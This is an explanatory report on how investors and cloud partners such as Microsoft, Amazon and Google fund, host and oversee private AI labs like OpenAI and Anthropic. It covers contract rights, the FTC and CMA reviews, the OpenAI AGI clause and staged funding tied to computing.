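# Investors and Cloud Partners as Overseers of Private AI Labs

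## Who funds and hosts the AI labs, and what does it mean to oversee them?

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, grew very large in the early 2020s, and the two best known did so without public shareholders. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, raised their money from venture funds and from technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which also supplied them with computers or chips. Google and Meta build comparable models, but they are publicly traded, so anyone can read their accounts.

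Few outsiders have any standing to look inside a private AI lab. Most of those who do have been its backers, a term that here covers all outside investors and cloud partners. A cloud partner rents a lab its computers, usually sells the lab's models as well, and often owns part of the lab. How far backers could check the labs depended on what they held, which in turn depended on why the labs had turned to them.

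### Why the money came from cloud companies

Training a large AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Few young companies can buy that many chips, so the labs rent them from cloud companies. Unlike an ordinary shareholder, a cloud company that invests in a lab gets part of its money back as rent, and it gains a large customer and a product to resell.

OpenAI's first big deal gave Microsoft more than the financial return a stock-market investor would have received. In 2019, OpenAI was a small research laboratory that had begun as a nonprofit. Its new for-profit arm capped investors' returns, with any profit above the cap going to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in that arm. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, Microsoft also became the only supplier of OpenAI's technology to businesses,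 and OpenAI agreed to run only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

Anthropic was not in a position to go public either. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, and its 2024 operating loss was $2.98 billion, nearly eight times that year's revenue, according to figures from the company's filing in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Public investors sometimes buy into companies with losses like these, but a listed company must publish its results every three months, and a lab with close rivals probably had good reason to put that off. Venture funds could supply hundreds of millions more easily than tens of billions. Spark Capital, a venture firm, reportedly put $777 million into Anthropic between 2023 and 2026, while Microsoft committed $13 billion to OpenAI.

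The deals became more complicated as they grew. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, after Anthropic had promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "circular financing" for investment that passes between companies and returns to its source. Such financing can be part of a healthy industry that sustains itself, the paper says, but it can also point to concentrated markets or to companies propping up one another's valuations.

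By 2026 even this source of money was too small, and Anthropic turned to the stock market in November. Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* puts the commitments to data centres and computing in Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, at more than $800 billion.

### What public shareholders can do

Shareholders in a listed company normally elect the directors and vote on mergers, and they see its accounts every quarter. If the company misleads them, they can sue, using its published statements as evidence. They can also sell their shares on any trading day, which lowers the share price and so reduces the wealth of founders and staff who own shares.

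Contracts give a private lab's backers some of these powers, though some backers get more than others. Everyone else has almost none. For example, OpenAI, one of the most valuable private companies in the world, does not publish its accounts, so outsiders had to estimate its losses in the summer of 2025 from Microsoft's. Microsoft uses the equity method, under which an investor books its share of the other company's profit or loss. It booked a loss of $3.1 billion on OpenAI for the three months to September 2025. OpenAI therefore lost about $11.5 billion in the quarter if Microsoft's share was 27%, or closer to $9.5 billion if it was 32.5%, a figure Microsoft gave for its stake before the most recent funding rounds. heise online's *Microsoft quarterly report reveals double-digit billion loss at OpenAI* puts the loss at up to $12.1 billion.

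Anthropic's investors outside the deal were in the same position until 2026. When the company began the process of listing in June, Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, still described the size of the two companies' interest as something the public was about to learn. The prospectus disclosed it and, among other things, showed that five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue.

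Listing does not give investors every power, though. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a special share, and a separate trust elects most of the board. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these arrangements would limit the influence of institutional and retail investors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. People who buy Anthropic's shares can read the accounts, sue and sell, but they cannot outvote the founders on general matters.

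Published accounts also reveal little about a lab's technical work. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could bring catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. The warning is frank, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular model is safe to release.

### Three tests of oversight

A backer oversees a lab to the extent that it learns what the lab is doing, can judge what it learns, and can penalize the lab if it dislikes what it finds. Owning shares in the lab or attending its meetings does not by itself amount to oversight.

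All three come in degrees, and a backer can meet them on one subject but not on another. Microsoft had to know OpenAI's profit or loss every quarter to prepare its own accounts, but that does not mean it knew what OpenAI's safety researchers had found in an unreleased model. Learning is also harder for those further from the lab. Cen and colleagues mapped the AI industry by running monthly web searches on 36 model developers and having a language model extract the relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. They warn that the map is incomplete because companies do not publish their private deals.

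Investors and cloud partners need technical expertise to judge a lab's models. Google employs AI researchers who could interpret a rival lab's test results if they were allowed to see them. A venture fund with a few dozen staff can assess a lab's finances but would usually have to hire someone to assess its models. The backers best equipped to judge a lab's technology are therefore often its competitors, which gives the lab a reason to tell them less.

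A backer could penalise a lab by voting out directors, refusing the next tranche (one instalment of a promised investment), declining to renew a computing contract, going to court, or selling its shares. It need not carry out the threat, so long as the lab believes that it would. The threat is less believable when carrying it out would also hurt the backer. Microsoft received $10 billion from its dealings with OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11% of its sales, according to figures in Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Any quarrel that stopped those payments would hurt both companies.

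An overseer can pass all three tests regardless of whose interest it serves. Suppose a lab postpones a product to do more safety testing. Its largest backer hears of the delay, has engineers who think the extra testing is unnecessary, and withholds a tranche of funding until the lab ships. That backer has learned, judged and imposed a cost, so it has overseen the lab in the full sense. So has a backer that withholds the same money until the lab repairs a dangerous flaw. The public would want only the second kind of oversight, but both backers use the same powers. Evidence that a backer has power over a lab is therefore not enough to show that the power protects anyone.

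### Kinds of backer, and what they hold

A strategic investor is a company that invests in a lab partly for business reasons beyond the return on its shares. It may want the lab as a customer, early use of its models, or a place in a market it might otherwise miss. Examples include Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, which invested €1.3 billion in the French lab Mistral AI in September 2025.

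Cloud partners also host the lab's work, bill it monthly and often sell its models in their own online marketplaces. A cloud partner that owns part of the lab is a strategic investor too, as Microsoft is in OpenAI and Amazon and Google are in Anthropic. Cen and colleagues stress that one organisation often fills several roles in the industry. Google fills more than most because it rents computers to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it.

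Venture investors buy shares in private companies to sell later at a profit. Unlike cloud partners, they don't also sell computing to the labs. Menlo Ventures had reportedly put about $1 billion into Anthropic since 2023 for a stake worth more than $14 billion by the time of the listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. With a gain like that within reach, a fund might well object to anything that delays a listing, but it might also fear a scandal just before one.

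Several legal devices decide how much of this interest turns into power.

A board observer may attend board meetings and read the papers but may not vote. The position helps a backer learn about a lab much more than it helps the backer penalize the lab.

Non-voting shares give their holders a claim on the company's value but no vote. Anthropic created a class of these shares, held mainly by its strategic partners. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that, under set conditions, they generally become ordinary voting shares when a partner transfers them to an unrelated party, which gives the new holder a vote.

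A convertible note is a loan that the lender can turn into shares on terms set in advance. Until the loan is converted, the lender is a creditor and has no shareholder's vote. As a lab's value rises, so does the value of the shares it would owe its lenders, and it must record the increase as a loss. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, but changes in the value of its notes and similar instruments helped bring its pre-tax loss to about $80.7 billion.

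A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This is a weaker safeguard than the name suggests, because the people who stand to benefit from the purpose have no right to enforce it. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over how directors weigh these interests. For a listed company, the threshold is $2 million worth of shares if that is less. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, roughly what Anthropic sought when it listed, 2% would be $28 billion, so listing made many more shareholders eligible to sue.

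### Who owns the labs

The labs' funders and hosts in December 2026 were as follows. A stake is dated if it is older than the lab's listing or comes from a particular report.

| Lab | Legal form | Who elects the board | Largest outside holders | Listed or private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Microsoft, about 24% (September 2026) | Private; preparing to list |
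| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the founders hold 50.1% of general shareholder votes | Amazon, about 14.7%; Google, about 13.7% | Listed since November 2026 |
| xAI | Subsidiary of SpaceX | SpaceX, as owner | None in xAI itself | Listed since June 2026, as part of SpaceX |
| Mistral AI | French simplified joint-stock company (SAS) | Its articles of association decide; French law does not require an SAS to have a board | ASML, about 11% (September 2025) | Private |

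Anthropic and xAI are no longer private. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed his AI lab xAI earlier in 2026 and sold shares to the public in June, raising $75 billion according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. OpenAI said the same month that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a listing, but that the listing might be some way off.

The evidence for the stakes in the table varies in quality. Microsoft put its stake at roughly 27% after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. The accounting writer Francine McKenna quotes the announcement, which counted every owner, including employees and the Foundation, and assumed that all convertible holdings had been converted. The figure was still approximately 27% in Microsoft's quarterly filing for March 2026, according to om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). The later figures, 25% in June and 24% in September,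 come from the news site TechCrunch by way of Infobae. Microsoft did not explain the drop, which does not necessarily mean that it sold shares, because a holder's percentage shrinks whenever a company issues new shares to other people.

Asianet Newsable calculated the Amazon and Google percentages from Anthropic's prospectus, assuming the shares would sell at the middle of the proposed price range. The final price could have changed them slightly. The Anthropic row omits venture funds because the company did not have to name holders of less than 5% who were not selling in the offering, and no filing supports the press reports of their stakes.

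The size of a shareholder's stake is a poor guide to who chooses a lab's directors. After the 2025 reorganisation, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI, slightly less than Microsoft, but it appoints the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of the directors through a single share with no economic value.

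## What rights do the contracts give, and do they amount to control?

Backers who cannot choose a lab's directors depend on the rights in their contracts, which companies rarely publish. Outsiders know some of the terms because competition regulators in the United States and Britain used their legal powers to obtain the contracts, and because Microsoft and OpenAI announced the main changes whenever they revised their deal.

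### What the FTC found

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand documents and written answers for research without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

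Each company had to produce its contracts and side letters. It also had to explain how far it influenced its partner's decisions about products, prices and staff, give the subjects and dates of regular meetings, and list any "governance or oversight rights", such as board seats.

The backers had obtained mostly financial rights. According to public figures collected by FTC staff, Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon had committed $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion to Anthropic. In return, they received shares or a claim on profits. Press reports said that all three deals also gave the backer part of the lab's revenue, and internal documents confirmed this for more than one of them. The labs had to spend much of the money on their backers' clouds, reportedly at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google.

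The staff also found "certain consultation, control, and exclusivity rights," which varied from deal to deal. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab. One gave the backer input on a subject that the FTC redacted, and at least one entitled it to advance notice of important decisions. These consultation rights let a backer give its views before a decision but not block it. The staff noted that backers had used these rights to differing extents.

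There is less evidence of control rights. The staff explain that a company can gain control through board seats, but in none of their examples does a backer choose directors. Microsoft had a board observer at OpenAI until July 2024. One person also sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, until 2023. This gave Microsoft a director with inside knowledge of OpenAI, but Microsoft had not appointed that person to OpenAI's board.

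The exclusivity rights were stronger. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, and it could not keep a substantially better version for its own customers. No other published term comes as close to giving a partner a say over when a model goes on sale. The term required the lab to treat its backer equally, but it did not require the lab to wait until a model was safe.

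The contracts also gave backers access to the labs' models and technical specifications, and to the methods used to build the models. At least one cloud partner saw weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance information. Some partners placed engineers inside each other's teams, and one company called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Backers with this much access could come to understand much of a lab's technology.

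But they had commercial reasons to want the access. One cloud partner described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete. At least one planned to train its models on its partner's outputs, and another document raised the risk of a backer "cloning" the lab's research.

The FTC study makes it hard to tell which backer holds which right. Because the FTC must protect trade secrets, its staff sometimes wrote "at least one partnership" instead of naming a company, and blacked out many figures and subjects. Readers cannot tell, for instance, which of Microsoft, Amazon and Google could expect advance notice of a lab's decisions.

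None of the rights that the FTC left unredacted concerns safety. The staff mention safety only when they quote a company spokesperson, who promised regular meetings between OpenAI and its stakeholders that would cover "safety and security" after Microsoft gave up its observer seat. That promise was a statement to the press and gave Microsoft no contractual right. The staff do not list the joint safety board through which Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed some models.

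The FTC study's silence on safety rights is fairly good evidence that they were not a prominent part of these deals, and weaker evidence that there were none. The FTC was studying competition, and its orders did not ask about testing or standards for releasing a model. But they did demand every agreement in full, so the staff would have had access to any safety clause. Such a clause may have been redacted, or the staff may have thought it irrelevant.

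Two of the FTC's commissioners, both Republicans, supported publishing the study but objected to part of it. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, thought its account of the partnerships was useful to Congress and the public. He dissented from section 5, on how the deals might affect competition, because he thought a quick study of three partnerships could not support conclusions about the industry's future. The staff had written that such an analysis was beyond the scope of their work. His objection does not apply to their description of the contracts.

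Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objection and also wanted the FTC to consider whether contracts between these companies might contain design requirements that restrict free speech. She pointed to commitments that some of the companies had made to the Biden administration about how they would develop AI, which included testing models for safety before release. A cloud partner that required similar testing in its contract might therefore have drawn the FTC's suspicion.

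### How Microsoft's deal with OpenAI changed

The FTC's findings stop in September 2024. Microsoft and OpenAI have since rewritten their agreement several times, and each time Microsoft gave up some of its exclusivity.

When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) said it planned to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its "preferred partner" for selling it. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later obtained the agreements and described them in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Only Microsoft was to commercialise what came out of the partnership, so OpenAI could apparently hold a technology back but had little freedom to sell it through anyone else.

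The early agreements also let Microsoft appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, a stronger right than any in the FTC's account. Microsoft never did so, and it lost the right when the companies signed new agreements in January 2023. OpenAI had already gained permission in 2021 to commercialise some things itself, but the CMA redacted what they were.

The 2023 agreements came with a further $10 billion and ran until 2030. They gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, meaning its models, code and methods, although OpenAI kept the same rights for itself. The two companies shared revenue from the use of the technology. OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure and buy supercomputers that Microsoft would build. But Microsoft's voting rights gave it only the usual protections for a financial investor, and a company wholly owned by the nonprofit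 kept control of OpenAI's strategy and management. The CMA mentions one more Microsoft right but redacts what it was.

The first of three revisions came in January 2025, when Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's only supplier of computing. In its place Microsoft took a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could go elsewhere only for what Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft also let OpenAI build extra capacity, mainly for research and training, which allowed Stargate, a $100 billion data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. Microsoft (2025) said that its access to OpenAI's technology, the revenue sharing and its exclusivity on OpenAI's API would continue to 2030. The API (application programming interface) is the channel through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

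The October 2025 agreement, which accompanied OpenAI's reorganisation as a public benefit corporation, ended Microsoft's right of first refusal and committed OpenAI to buying another $250 billion of Azure services (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI could develop products with other companies and sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud. In exchange, Microsoft's rights to models and products were extended by two years, to 2032, and it could now pursue artificial general intelligence alone or with others.

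Microsoft (2026) announced in April that OpenAI could serve all its products on any cloud and that Microsoft's own licence would no longer be exclusive. Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds, so the new terms partly reflected what it was doing.

| Term | 2023 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
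|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing | Azure only | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | First refusal ends; OpenAI commits $250 billion more to Azure | Azure remains the "primary" cloud |
| Sales through the API | Azure only | Azure only | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, though products ship first on Azure |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, to 2030, without AGI | No change | Exclusive until AGI; models and products to 2032, including those after AGI | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
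| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Share of revenue | Share of revenue, to 2030 | Share of revenue until experts verify AGI | Share of revenue to 2030, up to a total cap |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI declares it and experts verify it | The payments no longer depend on it |

Under the April 2026 terms, Microsoft keeps the licence, its large shareholding and a share of OpenAI's revenue. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts that share at 20%, with a cap that the companies have not disclosed. OpenAI's products still reach Azure first unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Its main loss is the power to keep OpenAI from dealing with others.

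The announcements contain few terms that could affect safety. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's rights to models made after AGI came with "appropriate safety guardrails", and OpenAI could publish the weights of its models, the numbers needed to run them, if the models met "requisite capability criteria". Microsoft also had to stay within limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before OpenAI had declared it. Neither company explained who would set the guardrails or whether the capability criteria were a minimum or a maximum. The guardrails seem to apply to Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models, so they would protect the public if Microsoft were careless but would give Microsoft no say if OpenAI were.

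### The AGI clause and who decides

OpenAI has long defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". From 2019 it offered to license only pre-AGI technology, and the later contracts left the rights to AGI with OpenAI. These terms would deny a commercial partner the most powerful systems, which gave the lab leverage over its backer.

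The definition of AGI was too vague for a contract worth billions. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, on how the 2023 agreement had dealt with the problem. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. By that standard, a system that outperformed every living scientist might not qualify if it couldn't make enough money.

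OpenAI alone decided whether it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare this too early. A declaration could have ended or changed Microsoft's rights under the partnership. The profit test made a frivolous declaration harder, but OpenAI still judged what its systems were "able" to earn.

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products whatever the panel found. The companies did not say who would choose the experts or what they would be allowed to examine. The panel was the only outside technical review in the published terms. It would have had to examine OpenAI's most advanced system closely, even though its job was to settle a commercial question.

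Microsoft would also have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, and to models meant only for research or internal use, once the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first. If Microsoft had been relying on those rights to monitor OpenAI's unreleased models, an AGI verdict would have ended them just when the models had become most powerful.

In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition and the procedure had not changed. Two months later they agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. He is probably right about its main effects, because the payments and the licence now end on set dates and there is no exclusivity left for AGI to terminate. However, the April announcement did not mention the research rights, so the panel may still have a role there.

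### Material influence and de facto control

The contracts set out Microsoft's rights, but reading them is not enough to determine whether those rights together amounted to control. The CMA had to decide this because British merger law applies only when two businesses "cease to be distinct", which can happen well before one buys the other.

The law recognises three levels of control. A company with material influence can affect another company's policy, for instance by vetoing proposals. With de facto control, it can determine that policy in practice, even without a majority of the votes. The highest level is legal control, which normally comes with a controlling shareholding. Policy here means the second company's market behaviour, including its strategic direction and ability to reach its commercial goals.

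A move from one level to a higher one, such as from material influence to de facto control, can count as a new merger. The CMA looks at the whole relationship, including votes, board seats, supply contracts and loans, and gives more weight to how it works in practice than to its legal form. In AI cases it has asked whether the lab depends so heavily on its partner that the partner can influence or control the lab's commercial policy. The CMA says there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control. Each covers a range, so a company can have a great deal of influence and still fall short of control.

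The CMA can review a deal only if the target also has enough sales in the UK, or if the two companies together supply more than 25% of some product or service there.

### The CMA's reasoning on Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA opened its case on 8 December 2023, less than three weeks after Sam Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive with Microsoft's support. It suspected that the episode had increased Microsoft's control or revealed an increase. It reached its decision on 5 March 2025.

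The CMA believed that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019, and Microsoft agreed. Agreeing carried little risk for Microsoft, because the CMA normally has to refer a merger for in-depth review within four months of the deal, or of learning the material facts if that is later. The CMA had not thought the 2019 investment worth investigating when OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK, and by 2023 it was too late. It could pursue a merger case only if Microsoft had since moved from material influence to de facto control.

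OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence, stressing that OpenAI alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. In September 2024, however, it told the CMA that Microsoft had some kind of hold over "five critical inputs", which are redacted in the published text, and gave examples of Microsoft using this as leverage. OpenAI was then seeking looser terms from Microsoft, so it had a motive to complain. The CMA did not have to take its word, because it also had both companies' internal documents.

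The CMA looked first at Microsoft's investment and formal rights. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but could not appoint directors, and its vetoes were mostly ordinary investor protections. The documents nevertheless showed that Microsoft was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and had at times used its position as the main funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy. The CMA also thought that Microsoft's possible use of one of the ordinary protections, during talks over OpenAI's restructuring, was consistent with a high degree of influence.

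However, OpenAI had found other sources of money. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia as well as Microsoft, and it arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with a group of banks. The nonprofit's board had also grown from four members to ten, most of them independent.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events of November 2023. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman for reasons unconnected with Microsoft and gave it less than an hour's notice of the public announcement. Microsoft then had very little direct contact with the directors. It hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and the CMA thought he might not have returned without this support. But Altman, the executives and the employees who threatened to resign had all pressed for his return too. Microsoft's views on the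 new board reached the directors through Altman and were not decisive.

This is a reasonable reading of who caused what, and it also shows that Microsoft's contractual rights gave it little power on the day. Microsoft had billions at stake but no right to be consulted before OpenAI's board removed the chief executive. Its power came afterwards, from being able to hire the people who wanted to leave.

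Computing was the second source of influence. OpenAI's need for computers had grown very quickly, and Microsoft had been its exclusive supplier. The CMA found that Microsoft could therefore put "significant pressure" on OpenAI, and that Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies on other clouds. The January 2025 changes reduced this dependence but did not end it, because Microsoft kept the API business and first refusal on new capacity. The CMA judged that Microsoft could still use computing to exert a high degree of influence.

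The third source was Microsoft's licence and the clauses that gave it a say over some of OpenAI's commercial plans. Internal documents apparently did not support what both companies had first told the CMA about these clauses, but the details are blacked out. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company used OpenAI's API to build its own product. OpenAI also discussed a deal with Apple, which Microsoft seems to have been content to allow. The published text shows that OpenAI took such plans to Microsoft, but it does not establish that Microsoft stopped the software collaboration.

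Weighing the evidence together, the CMA found that Microsoft could exert a "high degree of material influence" and had used it to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims. But OpenAI had found new investors and other suppliers of computing, and had pursued business with third parties, in ways that did not suit Microsoft. If Microsoft had determined OpenAI's policy, it would presumably have prevented some of this. The CMA concluded that Microsoft did not "currently" have de facto control, so there was no new merger to review.

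### Amazon, Google and the European Commission

The CMA also closed its two cases about Anthropic without an in-depth investigation. In September 2024 it dropped the Amazon case because Anthropic's UK sales were too small and the companies' combined share of supply was too low, so it did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. It closed the Google case that November after finding that Google had not acquired material influence.

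The European Commission asked in January 2024 whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under EU merger rules. The EU test is harder to meet than the British one because it requires a lasting change of control, not just material influence. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. She added that the Commission would keep examining whether the exclusivity terms harmed competitors, which it could do under other parts of competition law.

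### What "no jurisdiction" leaves open

A regulator's finding that it has no jurisdiction means only that a particular law does not let it review the deal. The CMA did not decide whether Microsoft's partnership reduces competition, and it said its decision was not a finding that there were no competition concerns.

The CMA's conclusion also concerns March 2025. It relied heavily on changes the companies had made in the previous few months, and the CMA did not rule on whether Microsoft had de facto control at some earlier point. The decision therefore does not show that Microsoft never controlled OpenAI.

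The CMA's test concerns who steers a company's commercial policy, not who oversees its safety. All the legible examples in the decision are commercial: which partners OpenAI could work with, where it ran its models and from whom it raised money. Microsoft could have had full de facto control without ever reading a safety test. It could also, in principle, have had a firm veto over dangerous releases and no other influence. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how much to spend on safety work, but a company trying to show its independence would be expected to say so.

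### Did political pressure decide the UK case?

In January 2025 the British government, which wanted its regulators to do more for economic growth, replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. Six weeks later the CMA closed its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI, which had lasted more than a year. Critics saw the timing as political, and the campaign group Foxglove argued that the government had let big technology companies weaken the regulator.

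The CMA gave a different explanation for the delay in its decision. It said the relationship was complex, the law offered no clear dividing line, and the facts kept changing, "as recently as January 2025". The dates partly support this. Microsoft loosened its hold on OpenAI's computing in the same month the chair changed, and the CMA had ended both Anthropic cases under the previous chair. The European Commission had also found no lasting control half a year earlier, though under its stricter test.

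None of this rules out the possibility that pressure affected the decision. Because there is no clear line between influence and control, officials could have decided a close case either way without misstating a fact, and Microsoft's "high degree" of influence suggests that this case was fairly close. Outsiders cannot judge how close from the published text because, at the companies' request, the CMA blacked out the passages they would need, including most of what Microsoft's and OpenAI's executives wrote to one another.

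## How much power comes from supplying money and computers?

The CMA found that much of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI came from what it supplied, and that this influence weakened once OpenAI found other investors and other computers. Any large backer has some of this power, whether or not it has a vote. A lab pays for computers long before the models it trains on them earn anything, so it has to keep raising money. It also needs computers constantly, to train new models and run existing ones for customers. A backer that provides money or computers can slow the supply, stop it or raise the price.

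Money is easier to replace than computers. A lab that falls out with one investor can look for another, whose money is just as useful. A large data centre takes a year or more to build, and software written for one company's chips needs reworking before it runs well on another's.

### Money paid in instalments

Backers often announce far more money than they hand over at first. On 20 April 2026 Amazon put $5 billion into Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion more. Four days later Google put in $10 billion and offered up to $30 billion more. This means 80% of Amazon's $25 billion and 75% of Google's $40 billion were conditional.

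How much power a funding condition gives a backer depends on who can meet it. In its announcement, Amazon described the later funding only as tied to "certain commercial milestones". Amazon (2026) gave more detail in a quarterly filing ten days later. Anthropic could draw nothing at first, but money would become available as Amazon itself reached milestones in delivering computing capacity. Anthropic could then draw on it whenever it chose, giving Amazon convertible notes or shares in return. Press accounts, including Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, describe the milestones as targets for Anthropic to meet, but Amazon's filing is the better evidence.

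On those terms, Amazon cannot withhold a tranche because it dislikes Anthropic's conduct. The arrangement works more like a supplier's loan, with the cash arriving when Anthropic has new computers to pay for. This makes Anthropic more vulnerable to late deliveries, since a delay would deprive it of both the computers and the money.

Google's condition is harder to assess because the companies did not name the performance targets involved. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026), the remaining $30 billion depended on Anthropic meeting them. If these are revenue targets, delaying a model for more testing could also delay Google's investment.

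Amazon's investment in OpenAI, part of a $110 billion funding round that OpenAI announced in February 2026, has a larger sum at stake. Amazon paid $15 billion and agreed to buy another $35 billion of shares once OpenAI either meets unnamed milestones or lists its shares in the United States, so 70% of the investment was conditional. Amazon may buy the shares earlier, and the agreement ends if it has not invested the money by 31 December 2028. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the milestone is artificial general intelligence, and notes that this leaves much room for interpretation. A listing is much easier to verify, so the deal gives OpenAI an incentive to go public. Investors had earlier used staged funding in a similar way, making part of OpenAI's funding depend on a change in its legal form.

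None of the published conditions concerns safety. Amazon's money in Anthropic almost certainly has no safety condition, because the filing describes what must happen before the money is released. The targets in the other two deals are secret and could include a safety test, but a backer or lab that had agreed to one would have had good reason to advertise it.

The conditions have also turned out to be fairly soft. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and said that $15 billion of it was money cloud companies had already promised, including $5 billion from Amazon. Amazon had used an option to invest early, which cut the rest of its facility to $15 billion, according to AllMind's account of Amazon's July filing. Google's outstanding commitment had fallen to $20 billion by the time Anthropic published its prospectus, so most or all of the other $10 billion probably came from Google. The remaining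 $50 billion came from other investors, which suggests that no single backer could have stopped Anthropic by refusing to pay.

The table compares the money from each backer with what the lab has promised to spend with that backer. The Anthropic figures come from the prospectus, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, and the OpenAI figures come from Amazon's April filing.

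| Backer and lab | Paid | Still to come | What releases the rest | Lab's spending commitment to the backer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | About $18 billion | Up to $15 billion | Amazon's delivery of computing capacity | $110 billion to 2036 |
| Google and Anthropic | About $23 billion | $20 billion | Unnamed performance targets | $114.5 billion to 2033 |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $15 billion | $35 billion | Unnamed milestones or a US listing | $138 billion, most of it over eight years |

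Even if the backers pay every tranche, their money will cover only 30% to 38% of what the labs owe them for computing. The labs must get the rest from customers or other investors.

### Who gets the computers

Anthropic told prospective investors that the growth of advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", meaning computing power. Amazon's situation in 2026 supports this. Gerut (2026), in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, reported that the company planned to spend that sum mostly on data centres and chips and still expected to have too little capacity to meet demand. A supplier with too little capacity has to choose which customers wait.

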